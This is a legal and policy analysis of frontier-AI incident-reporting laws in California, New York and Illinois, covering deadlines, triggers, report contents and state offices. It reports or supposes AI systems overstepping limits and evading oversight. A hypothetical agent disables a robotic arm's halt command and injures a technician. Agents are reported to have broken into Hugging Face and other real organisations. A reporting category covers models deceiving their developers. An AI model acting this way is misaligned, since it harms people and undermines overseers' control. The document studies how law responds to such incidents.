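Most of this language had already appeared in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "artificial intelligence safety incident", and its items on autonomous behaviour, weights and failed controls match New York's almost word for word. It also has the same 72-hour deadline and the same reasonable-belief wording, though reports would have gone only to the Attorney General.

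SB 1047 covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, whereas the New York bill covered one that gave evidence of an increased risk. If a model in ordinary use tried, unprompted, to break into a power company's network and failed, the attempt would be good evidence that the risk was higher than anyone had thought, so New York's wording would have covered it more easily. Under SB 1047, a lawyer could argue that the failed attempt left the grid as safe as before and so did not increase the risk.

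The New York bill also covered more kinds of unauthorized use than SB 1047, which covered it only where the use was "to cause or materially enable critical harm". New York's bill was mostly narrower on the scale of harm. SB 1047 set its property threshold at $500 million, included "mass casualties" without giving a number, and had a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity, which the New York bill lacked.

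Legislators had already cut the bill before they passed it. An earlier print, S6953-A, which the New York State Senate also published, required annual independent audits and protected employees who disclosed dangers. That print lacked the item on known critical harm, and under it incident reports went only to the homeland security division, which had to show them to the Attorney General on request. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the audits and employee protections among the provisions that the March 2026 amendment removed, but neither was in the bill that passed.

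### Six months between passage and signature

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign it, veto it, or negotiate a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes. No formal rule makes the legislature keep such an agreement, but no legislature has broken one, according to *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on about one bill in seven.

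When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, the New York sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, urged Hochul to follow. Their statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), likened their bill to California's. The comparison could also help those who wanted a weaker bill. AI companies and start-ups were soon pressing Hochul to make the New York bill more like SB 53, which was considerably weaker.

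The journalist Issie Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. In the second week of December, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with funding from the same firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running advertisements against Bores, who was a candidate for Congress. The advertisements attacked the bill by name. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and the industry association Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

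On Tuesday 9 December, Hochul sent legislators proposed changes that replaced the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53. Lapowsky broke the story, in which one source who had reviewed the changes described the governor's position as "Take it or leave it". Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed the story's substance from a copy of the proposal.

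The early accounts conflict on incident reporting. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites a person familiar with the negotiations who said the requirement to report security incidents was gone. Dayen's sources described a duty to report within 15 days, or sooner if there was an imminent risk of death. Dayen's account is almost certainly right, since SB 53 contains the same duty and Axios described the new text as nearly verbatim SB 53. Axios' source probably meant that the bill's own reporting clause was gone.

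Hochul's reasons are less clear. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the political spending had scared her. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations have no influence on the governor's decisions. Supporters of the bill had also raised money for her, including $250,000 at a fundraiser that Bores held, and Dayen heard suggestions that she had left the bill pending to collect money from both sides. The claims that money influenced her rest on timing and unnamed sources. Lapowsky also reported that Tech:NYC had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE bill's language to SB 53's, so the proposal went further than New York's own industry lobby had asked.

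### The December agreement

Hochul and legislators first reached a stalemate, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), with Hochul treating her text as a best offer and legislators unable to accept it. They broke the stalemate by agreeing to use California's text as the base and strengthen it in a few places. The main gains were the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report on reasonable belief, and a new state office to run the law. Smaller gains concerned the safety plans that large developers must publish. These must now describe "in detail" how the company "handles" a risk, while Hochul's text had asked only how it approached one.

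Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. She signed the June text, which did not yet include the agreed changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The amending bills, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, followed on 6 and 8 January, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It repeals and replaces the whole article that the 2025 bill had added to the General Business Law.

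The 2025 bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which, counting from 19 December, was 19 March 2026. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after 19 March. Read literally, the two texts put New York's stricter duty in force for about a week, though it is hard to imagine the state enforcing a law that both sides had agreed to repeal.

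### Three texts side by side

The middle column of the table is based on press accounts by Dayen, Lapowsky and Route Fifty. Where they describe the two texts as nearly identical, the column uses SB 53 to fill gaps in their accounts.

| | 2025 RAISE bill | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Known critical harm, or one of four kinds of event | SB 53's four categories | SB 53's four categories |
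| What the event must involve | Evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Actual harm, except for deception of the developer | Actual harm, except for deception of the developer |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in it | An incident that has definitely taken place | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief in it |
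| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Attorney General and homeland security division | Not named in the press accounts | DFS office; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Who must report | Large developers, by spending on computing | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
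| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |

The sponsors recovered everything they had lost on deadlines and gained a 24-hour rule that their own bill had lacked, but they recovered none of what they had lost on the definition of an incident. New York will therefore receive reports of the same events as California, only sooner, plus reports of some suspected incidents that turn out not to be incidents. Neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline starts to run when a model has been stolen but has not yet hurt anyone, so the shorter deadline makes no difference in that case.

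The amendments widened the reporting duty in one respect. The 2025 bill required incident reports only from large developers, while the amended act requires them from every frontier developer, even one with no revenue. Complaints about the deal tended to miss this change. Lapowsky's sources objected that a revenue test would exempt companies that had built powerful models but were not yet earning much, which is true of the published safety plans and the fines but not of incident reports.

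The sources also complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook" by removing the clause on knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. The clause would have made a distilled model a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, regardless of how many operations its training took. But its developer would have had to report only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the clause would have missed a developer whose advantage was training cheaply.

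The amendments also cut the maximum fines. The smallest company that New York can now fine over a missed report has just over $500 million in revenue. Its maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, whereas the 2025 bill would have allowed 2 percent. The amended act also drops the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids an action.

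That power mattered most for the 2025 bill's ban on large developers deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "deploy" to include the company's own use of the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A serious incident report could have given the Attorney General grounds to ask a court to take a model out of service. Under the amended act, a company may release a model that has failed its safety tests, as Lapowsky pointed out about Hochul's draft. The act still restrains large developers indirectly, because they can be fined for not complying with their own published frameworks, but each company writes its own framework.

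The amendments may reduce the underreporting that Bommasani and colleagues warn about. Under the 2025 bill, a developer would have sent its incident reports straight to the Attorney General, who could seek $10 million and an order against the model. Under the amendments, reports go to the DFS office, which only has to consider passing them to the Attorney General. Nobody can know whether companies will tell the office more before the first reports arrive in 2027.

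### How each side described the result

The sponsors claimed a win and compared the law with California's. Their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists what New York has and SB 53 lacks: the 72-hour reporting deadline, the duty to report on reasonable belief, the office and the fees that fund it, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It does not mention the wider definition or the ban. Gounardes told reporters that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". Bores argued that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry wanted it to be.

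Gounardes was right at the time about deadlines, fines and the power to make rules. He was wrong about employees, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies and the RAISE Act has no equivalent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Bores has the slightly stronger argument about the ceiling, since the additions change how quickly and to whom companies report but hardly change what they report.

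Hochul stressed the law's similarity to California's. In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, she called the law "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and similarly praised the law as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Policy researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also thought the act harmonized with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

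## The 24-hour, 72-hour and 15-day deadlines

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will give it 72 hours to report one to the DFS office, a deadline that New York's sponsors won back during the December 2025 talks. All three state laws add a 24-hour rule for incidents that put people in immediate danger. Each period starts when the developer knows enough about the incident, not when the incident happens, and the states differ on how much it has to know.

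| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it | learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Cal OES | DFS office | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
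| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

### What starts each clock

SB 53 requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define "discovering." In the robotic arm case, the staff know at once that the technician's wrist is broken, but they may need days to learn from the logs that the agent had disabled the halt command, which makes the workplace accident a loss of control. The 15 days could start with the accident, with the first good evidence that the agent disabled the command, or with proof that it did.

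Knowing about the accident alone probably doesn't count as discovering a critical safety incident, because a broken wrist isn't one. But the developer shouldn't be able to wait for a legal opinion. Once its engineers know what the agent did and that someone got hurt, the company has discovered the incident, even if its lawyers need another week to decide that those facts amount to "loss of control". It is harder to say how sure the engineers must be of the facts. The rule that courts construe SB 53 liberally favours starting the deadline early. But SB 53 doesn't use SB 1047's reasonable-belief wording, so a developer could argue, probably successfully, that the change was deliberate and that a strong suspicion is not yet a discovery.

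Under New York's S8828, the 72 hours run "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger applies if the facts would support that belief, even if no one at the company has formed it. For example, the 72 hours have probably started once an engineer reads a log entry showing that the agent deleted the halt command just before the injury, even if she thinks the timing was a coincidence.

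Because the word "or" joins New York's two triggers, a developer could claim that it complies by reporting within 72 hours of a formal determination, however long it had held a reasonable belief. A court would probably count from whichever came first, because otherwise a company could make the belief trigger almost meaningless by delaying its determination. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the problem by using only the reasonable-belief trigger. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois window as matching New York's, which is true of its length but not its triggers.

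Under the laws' wording, the deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident, but people often describe them as running from the incident itself. The opening summary of the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", although the body of the analysis is correct. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the Illinois bill in the House, described the deadline as 72 hours from when incidents occur, in remarks quoted by Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station. A developer that discovers an incident two years late is still on time if it reports within the required period after the discovery.

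Neither state counts from the day a careful developer would have noticed the incident, so a company that rarely reads its logs has longer to report than one that reads them every morning. The only check on this is the indirect requirement that large developers publish and follow a description of how they identify critical safety incidents.

### When people are in immediate danger

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury must disclose it within 24 hours to an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The wording is almost identical in all three states. The appropriate authority might be the local police for a gas release, or the FBI for an AI agent's attack on a hospital's network.

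The authority that receives an urgent disclosure need not be the office that receives ordinary reports. Goodwin's client summary combines the two duties, which makes it seem that urgent disclosures also go to Cal OES. Cal OES could perhaps count as a public safety agency, since it coordinates disaster response, but the committee's analysis explains that police can respond quickly in ways that Cal OES may not be able to. The DFS office is part of a financial regulator, and it is hard to think of an emergency in which it would be the right office to contact first.

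The disclosure must also be "as required by law", which probably means that the developer must follow any other law on whom to tell or how. If the phrase instead limited the duty to cases where another law already requires contacting the authorities, the 24-hour rule would add nothing. The laws prescribe no form for the urgent disclosure, so a telephone call should be enough, whereas Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs SB 53 submissions to a secure online portal.

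The 24-hour rule is narrower than it seems because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. In three of the four categories, someone must already have been harmed, so the rule mostly helps prevent further harm. For example, a known plan to use stolen weights in an imminent attack doesn't trigger the rule if nobody has been hurt yet.

The 24-hour deadline for urgent disclosure starts when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. If a developer learns on Monday that a group used its stolen model to injure three people, and on Thursday that the same group is planning another attack, the 24 hours start on Thursday.

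New York's urgent rule applies when a developer "discovers" a risk, while its ordinary rule applies when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Read literally, these rules could require a developer to report a suspected incident to the DFS office before it had to warn the police. But a risk is a matter of probability, so a developer can discover one without having proved its cause. A company that spent a week reading logs while the danger continued would have a poor defence for the delay.

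### Whether the ordinary report is still due

California and New York both make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour paragraph. Lawyers use that phrase to show which provision controls if two conflict, so a developer could argue that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. The committee's analysis can be quoted for and against this argument. Its opening summary gives the 15-day deadline "unless" there is an imminent threat, in which case the developer reports to law enforcement. Twenty pages later, it says that after alerting law enforcement, developers "would then still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES.

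The later passage is the better guide because it sets out how the two duties fit together, and the rest of the statute makes more sense under that reading. Cal OES has to review developers' reports and summarize them every year, which it could hardly do if the most dangerous incidents were reported only to the police. A developer can also perform both duties without conflict, because they have different recipients. Illinois left out the phrase "subject to", and Didech said that developers facing an imminent risk "must also report" to law enforcement.

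A developer that has called the police therefore almost certainly still has to file the ordinary report by its original deadline, and filing it when in doubt has little downside.

### An incident on Monday 1 March 2027

Suppose both SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the developer with the robotic arm. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers establish that the agent disabled the halt command and that the arm then broke the technician's wrist. There is an imminent risk of serious injury if the arm is still moving and staff can't get clear of it, but not if someone has cut the power.

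One fact is different in the last column of the table. On Monday morning the engineers have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the agent was responsible, but they don't confirm this until 09:00 on Monday 8 March. The power is off throughout.

| Who must hear | Confirmed on 1 March, danger continuing | Confirmed on 1 March, danger over | Reasonable belief on 1 March, confirmed on 8 March, danger over |
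|---|---|---|---|
| Police or another appropriate authority | 09:00, Tuesday 2 March | No duty | No duty |
| DFS office | 09:00, Thursday 4 March | 09:00, Thursday 4 March | 09:00, Thursday 4 March |
| Cal OES | Tuesday 16 March | Tuesday 16 March | Tuesday 23 March if discovery requires confirmation, otherwise Tuesday 16 March |

The California dates exclude the day of discovery, as is usual when counting days. If the Illinois law also covered the developer, the developer would have to report to both Illinois offices by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March in all three cases.

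In the last column, New York's deadline passes four days before the developer is certain. The deadline would be later if Monday's suspicion were too weak to count as a reasonable belief. If the engineers knew on Monday only that the arm had moved oddly, and found the deleted halt command in the logs at 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March, the New York report would be due at 09:00 on Saturday 6 March, because the RAISE Act does not pause the deadline at weekends. If a court let developers count from their own formal determination, the report would be due at 09:00 on Thursday 11 March.

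If the danger is continuing, the choice of reading also affects the deadline for calling the police. A developer that treated the danger as undiscovered until it had confirmed the cause on 8 March would claim to have until 09:00 on Tuesday 9 March, five days after the DFS office would have received its report. The sensible deadline is Tuesday 2 March, because anyone in the room on Monday 1 March could see that the arm might hit somebody else.

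New York's deadline falls 12 days before California's if the facts are clear on Monday, and up to 19 days before it if they are not. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a developer that has already written a report for New York can send Cal OES much the same document, and some will prefer to deal with both offices at once. But SB 53 doesn't require the earlier report, and a developer that only suspects an incident may prefer to wait until it is sure before telling a second regulator.

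### Who inside the company has to know

Each law's deadlines run from when "the frontier developer" discovers or learns something, but the laws don't specify whose knowledge within the company counts. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. By that standard, a safety engineer's knowledge counts and a rumour that reaches the sales team probably doesn't. SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It uses the term only to protect whistleblowers, but a court might borrow it to decide whose knowledge counts.

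A company would have a weak argument that it discovers an incident only when its executives hear of it. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous warnings from staff, and to share those warnings with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the 15 days started only then, a developer could comply with both rules and still report an incident more than three months after its own staff had described it.

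If monitoring software flags an agent's behaviour at 02:00 on Monday and nobody opens the alert until Thursday, the reporting deadlines probably run from Thursday, because "discovering" and "learning" most naturally describe what a person does. The company might have to explain to the Attorney General why nobody looked for three days, but it would not have missed the reporting deadline.

### When a victim or researcher finds it first

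The developer's deadline doesn't start until information about the incident reaches the company, even if a victim already knows about it. Both laws require every frontier developer that releases a model to publish a way for people to contact it, and New York will also require large developers to name three people who can take questions from government. A police call to one of those three would plainly count as reaching the company, but an email to the public address might not count until someone reads it.

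To start New York's 72-hour deadline, the message must also contain enough to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. An outside researcher who writes that a model "seems to be hiding things" has given the developer a reason to investigate, but not enough for that belief. A hospital that sends records tying an injury to a particular account on the developer's service has probably provided enough, and the 72 hours would run from that message. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only after checking the hospital's claim against its own logs.

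The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how the deadlines would apply, setting aside for now Cal OES's view that it was not reportable. Arnold and Llerena recount that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous AI agent, and that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. The 16 July disclosure alone would not have told OpenAI that the agents were its own, but it must have known by 21 July. A California report would therefore have been due no later than 5 August, and a New York report, had that state's law been in force, no later than 24 July.

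Arnold and Llerena also want officials to be able to find out how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected parties. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a deadline for alerting them, because both laws require reports only to authorities. Under these two laws, a developer could tell the police within 24 hours and Cal OES within 15 days but never tell the company its agents had attacked.

### Amended reports

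A California developer that learns more after filing its initial report "may file an amended report". New York and Illinois have the same provision. This makes a short deadline easier to meet because developers don't have to finish investigating before they file.

But the word "may" makes any follow-up to the first filing optional. The developer has no deadline for amending its report and no express duty to do so, even if it finds that the harm was much worse than it first reported. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A first report that was honest when filed would normally fall within that exception.

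Amendments will probably matter most in New York, where developers must report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and some of those beliefs will be wrong. If the engineers with the robotic arm later found that a colleague had deleted the halt command by mistake, the developer could amend its report to say so. The RAISE Act has no procedure for withdrawing a report.

### The arguments for speed and for delay

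The arguments for fast reporting come mainly from the legislatures. California's findings call timely reporting "essential", and New York's make the same point. The committee's analysis adds that the reporting system is meant to let people identify and reduce harms before they become catastrophes.

In the letter reproduced in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovery. They asked for a flexible deadline that allowed for investigation, and for at least 60 days to correct any violation. The case for a flexible deadline is weak, because the 15 days don't start until the developer has discovered an incident, the report can be short, and the developer can amend it later. The developer cannot put off deciding whether the event meets the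 definition of a critical safety incident, which is mostly work for lawyers.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report more kinds of incident than the laws now require, but think many reports could come later. In their view, only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response from law enforcement and others. For the rest, including events like the Hugging Face breach, a slower timetable would let the company concentrate on containing the problem. Where a quick report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account once the incident is over or officials ask for it.

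The state laws already come close to the first half of that proposal, because the initial report is little more than a notice, but they lack the second half, because the fuller account is voluntary. Requiring that account would help the state more than shortening California's 15-day deadline, at least for an incident that is already over. Cal OES could probably do no more about the technician's wrist injury on day three than on day 15.

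The 72-hour deadline is most useful for incidents in the deception category. A model that has been hiding its activity from its developer may be running for thousands of customers. The 24-hour rule may not apply, because there may be no injuries and the danger may be too diffuse to count as imminent. Fifteen days is a long time to leave the authorities unaware of such an incident, and telling them within three takes little extra work if the developer has prepared. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to set up procedures for spotting and reporting incidents before the law takes effect, which would spare engineers much of the paperwork while they are containing the problem.

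## What a report contains and what the state offices do with it

A report that satisfies SB 53 can fit on half a page. The law requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism that covers four items, and the RAISE Act gives the DFS office the same list:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

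To report the incident that broke the technician's wrist, a developer could give the date as "1 March 2027" and the reason it qualifies as "loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury". It could then describe in two sentences how an agent disabled the halt software and a robotic arm hit someone, and answer "yes" to whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. That report would probably comply in both states.

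The reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident will often be the hardest entry to write, because they commit the company to a reading of the statute. A developer that enters "loss of control" has conceded in writing that it lost control of its model. In New York, where a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough to start the reporting period, lawyers will presumably write that the event "may" qualify. Because the reports are confidential, only the state offices could compare a few years of these entries to see how companies understand phrases like "materially increased".

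A report gives a single date for the incident, but neither law specifies which date counts when, for example, thieves copy a model's weights in March and use them to injure people in November. A bigger gap is that the four required items don't include the date of discovery, even though California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. A developer that had known about an incident for two months could fill in all four truthfully without revealing that the report was late.

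The item on internal use was added late. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had only the other three items, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### What an investigator would still want to know

The four items don't include the model's name. An official who read the entry about the robotic arm wouldn't know whether the same agent was running machinery for customers, how it got permission to change the halt software, whether it had tried before, or whether anyone had switched it off. Neither law expressly requires developers to keep incident logs, though both require them to keep for five years any passage they redact from their published documents.

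Companies can give a much fuller account when they choose to. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threats policy at Anthropic, did so at an August 2026 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She said that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. In those cases, she said, its models broke into real organizations with very basic techniques, operating as if they were still in an exercise. She said the intrusions affected no customer data and the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked them. She added that the company had halted testing, told the organizations and brought in an outside group.

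Her account covered the cause, method, damage and response. If the incidents had been reportable, a bare description of them would have satisfied SB 53. But the account came from the company itself, and legislators had no way to test the claim about safeguards.

An investigator would need access, and even one the developer invites may not get much. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reported that the outside researchers OpenAI let in after the intrusion agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI said the open question was what OpenAI knew and when. A developer's report to Cal OES wouldn't have to answer that question, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand documents, interview staff or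 inspect systems. The Attorney General, who has investigative powers under other laws, has announced his own investigation.

Cal OES could add questions to its form, since the four items are only the required minimum. Developers probably wouldn't have to answer the added questions, though, because Cal OES, unlike New York's DFS office, can't make binding rules about what a report contains.

### The portal and the people behind it

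California receives reports through an online portal. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) invites developers and members of the public to confidentially submit incident reports and the periodic summaries of risk from internal use. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that handles cyber threats. The center is a more obvious place to send reports of stolen weights or an agent that hacks a hospital than reports of a nerve agent release. On 10 August 2026, Governor Newsom announced a new AI cyber defense group inside the center.

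Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't define it, so an official could arguably comply by reading a report once and filing it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, concludes that early choices will shape how California manages these risks for years, and that the state will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. How to sort incoming reports is one of those early choices. Michael Chen, who contributed to the report, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied the law closely. Another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the study that Newsom commissioned, now works at Anthropic. Few people can read a frontier incident report well,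 and the state has to compete for them with the companies that file the reports.

Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the governor's study, told the news site CalMatters that SB 53's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that carry it out and on their resources. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 doesn't charge developers for that work.

### Why the reports don't go to the Attorney General

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 assigned the Attorney General to receive and review incident reports. By 5 September, the bill had moved both tasks to Cal OES. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said at the 11 September hearing that the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor" since July, according to the CalMatters (2025) transcript. The committee's synopsis for that hearing lists thirteen changes made to address opposition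 concerns, but the new recipient for incident reports isn't among them, so the reason for that change has to be inferred.

The most persuasive explanation for moving the reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES is that a company will tell less to an office that might take it to court, and only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Cal OES also has the relevant expertise that Bommasani and colleagues wanted in a recipient, at least in emergencies and cybersecurity. Politics may have mattered as well, since the same amendments further reduced the Attorney General's role by removing the power to redefine which developers the law covers.

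The Attorney General kept responsibility for the reports that employees make to the state, perhaps because existing law already required that office to run a whistleblower hotline.

Cal OES and the Attorney General are less separate than they seem, because nothing in SB 53 stops Cal OES from giving the Attorney General an incident report. The law also names the Attorney General as one of the two offices that may pass reports onward, which implies that the Attorney General sometimes has them. A cautious company will therefore write its report as if prosecutors will read it.

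### Who else may see a report

Members of the public can't obtain an incident report through a records request in either state, but this doesn't clearly forbid officials to talk about an incident if they think people need to know.

In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. CalMatters notes that even legislators may receive a report with passages removed because the company calls them trade secrets.

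New York's rules favor sharing more than California's do. The DFS office may send reports to any other governmental entity, and the New York State Senate's text lists reasons to do so, such as the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate. The office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General. It "may" weigh trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must. The exemption from records requests also covers copies the office sends to other agencies, although a state law can't bind a federal agency. A federal agency's copy would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exceptions for trade secrets.

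This difference could matter when an incident is reportable in both states. Because New York's deadline is 72 hours, its office will often receive a report first and could forward it to Cal OES well before the California report is due. California's officials probably lack express authority to forward reports to New York, since "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own.

Neither office has a duty to warn anyone or a deadline for doing so. If a report revealed a flaw in monitoring software that several developers use, the office could tell the other developers, subject to those cautions about trade secrets and security.

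Confidentiality from the public is also the only protection a reporting company gets. Neither law bars officials from using a report against the company that filed it, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves everyone's rights and remedies under other laws. The injured technician's lawyer could still try to obtain the company's copy of the report in a lawsuit.

### The annual reports

The public will learn about these incidents mainly through a yearly report. Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date for every January through 2038. In August 2026, before the first due date, it showed no report filed.

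More than a year can pass between the discovery of an incident and its appearance in an annual report. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026 and uses all 15 days allowed for reporting it, Cal OES receives the report on 4 January 2027, too late for the first annual report. The law would not require the incident to appear until the next one, due on 1 January 2028. It could appear even later, because the annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the review has no deadline.

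Anonymity is also hard with so few companies. If Brookings is right that the law covers about five to eight developers, a sentence about an agent that broke into a software company might identify the developer to anyone who follows the news. To prevent that, Cal OES would have to remove almost everything except the number of incidents. SB 53 also bars it from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. CalMatters pointed out that the public won't learn which models were involved.

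A count would still be useful if it came with the category of each incident. If legislators read that there were two incidents, both involving deception of the developer, they would learn that a model had hidden something serious from its developer, which is more than they could learn from any other document the law requires. But SB 53 does not require Cal OES to give the categories.

New York's office must produce its own report each year, starting on 1 January 2028. The report has the same limits. It must include any changes to the law that the office recommends, and may include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It goes to the governor, the leaders of both legislative chambers and the senior members of two technology committees.

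### New York's office

The RAISE Act refers to the DFS office only as "the office" and places it under the superintendent of financial services, whose department supervises the state's banks and insurers. A financial regulator is an odd choice to receive reports about AI agents that escape human control, but the department has long experience of making companies register, pay fees and answer questions.

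The department divides the full cost of administering the law among large frontier developers "pro rata". The law doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, so the department probably has to choose. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies qualified, equal shares would be $1 million each. If shares were based on revenue instead, a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would pay very little and Google's parent would pay most of the cost.

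The same companies must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important facts change. The statement lists the company's trading names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also name everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of at least 50 percent, and many will have none. These statements give the office a list of companies it should expect to hear from, which Cal OES lacks under SB 53.

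The office's strongest advantage is its power to make rules. It may adopt any rules it needs to carry out the act, and it may "consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A developer's lawyer might argue that this doesn't let the office impose those requirements, but the power to consider them would be pointless otherwise. So the office could probably require the model's name, the date of discovery and a full account once the incident is over. The act mentions "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols", though the comma after "information" may be a mistake. Without it, the phrase would refer only to plans for sharing information after an incident.

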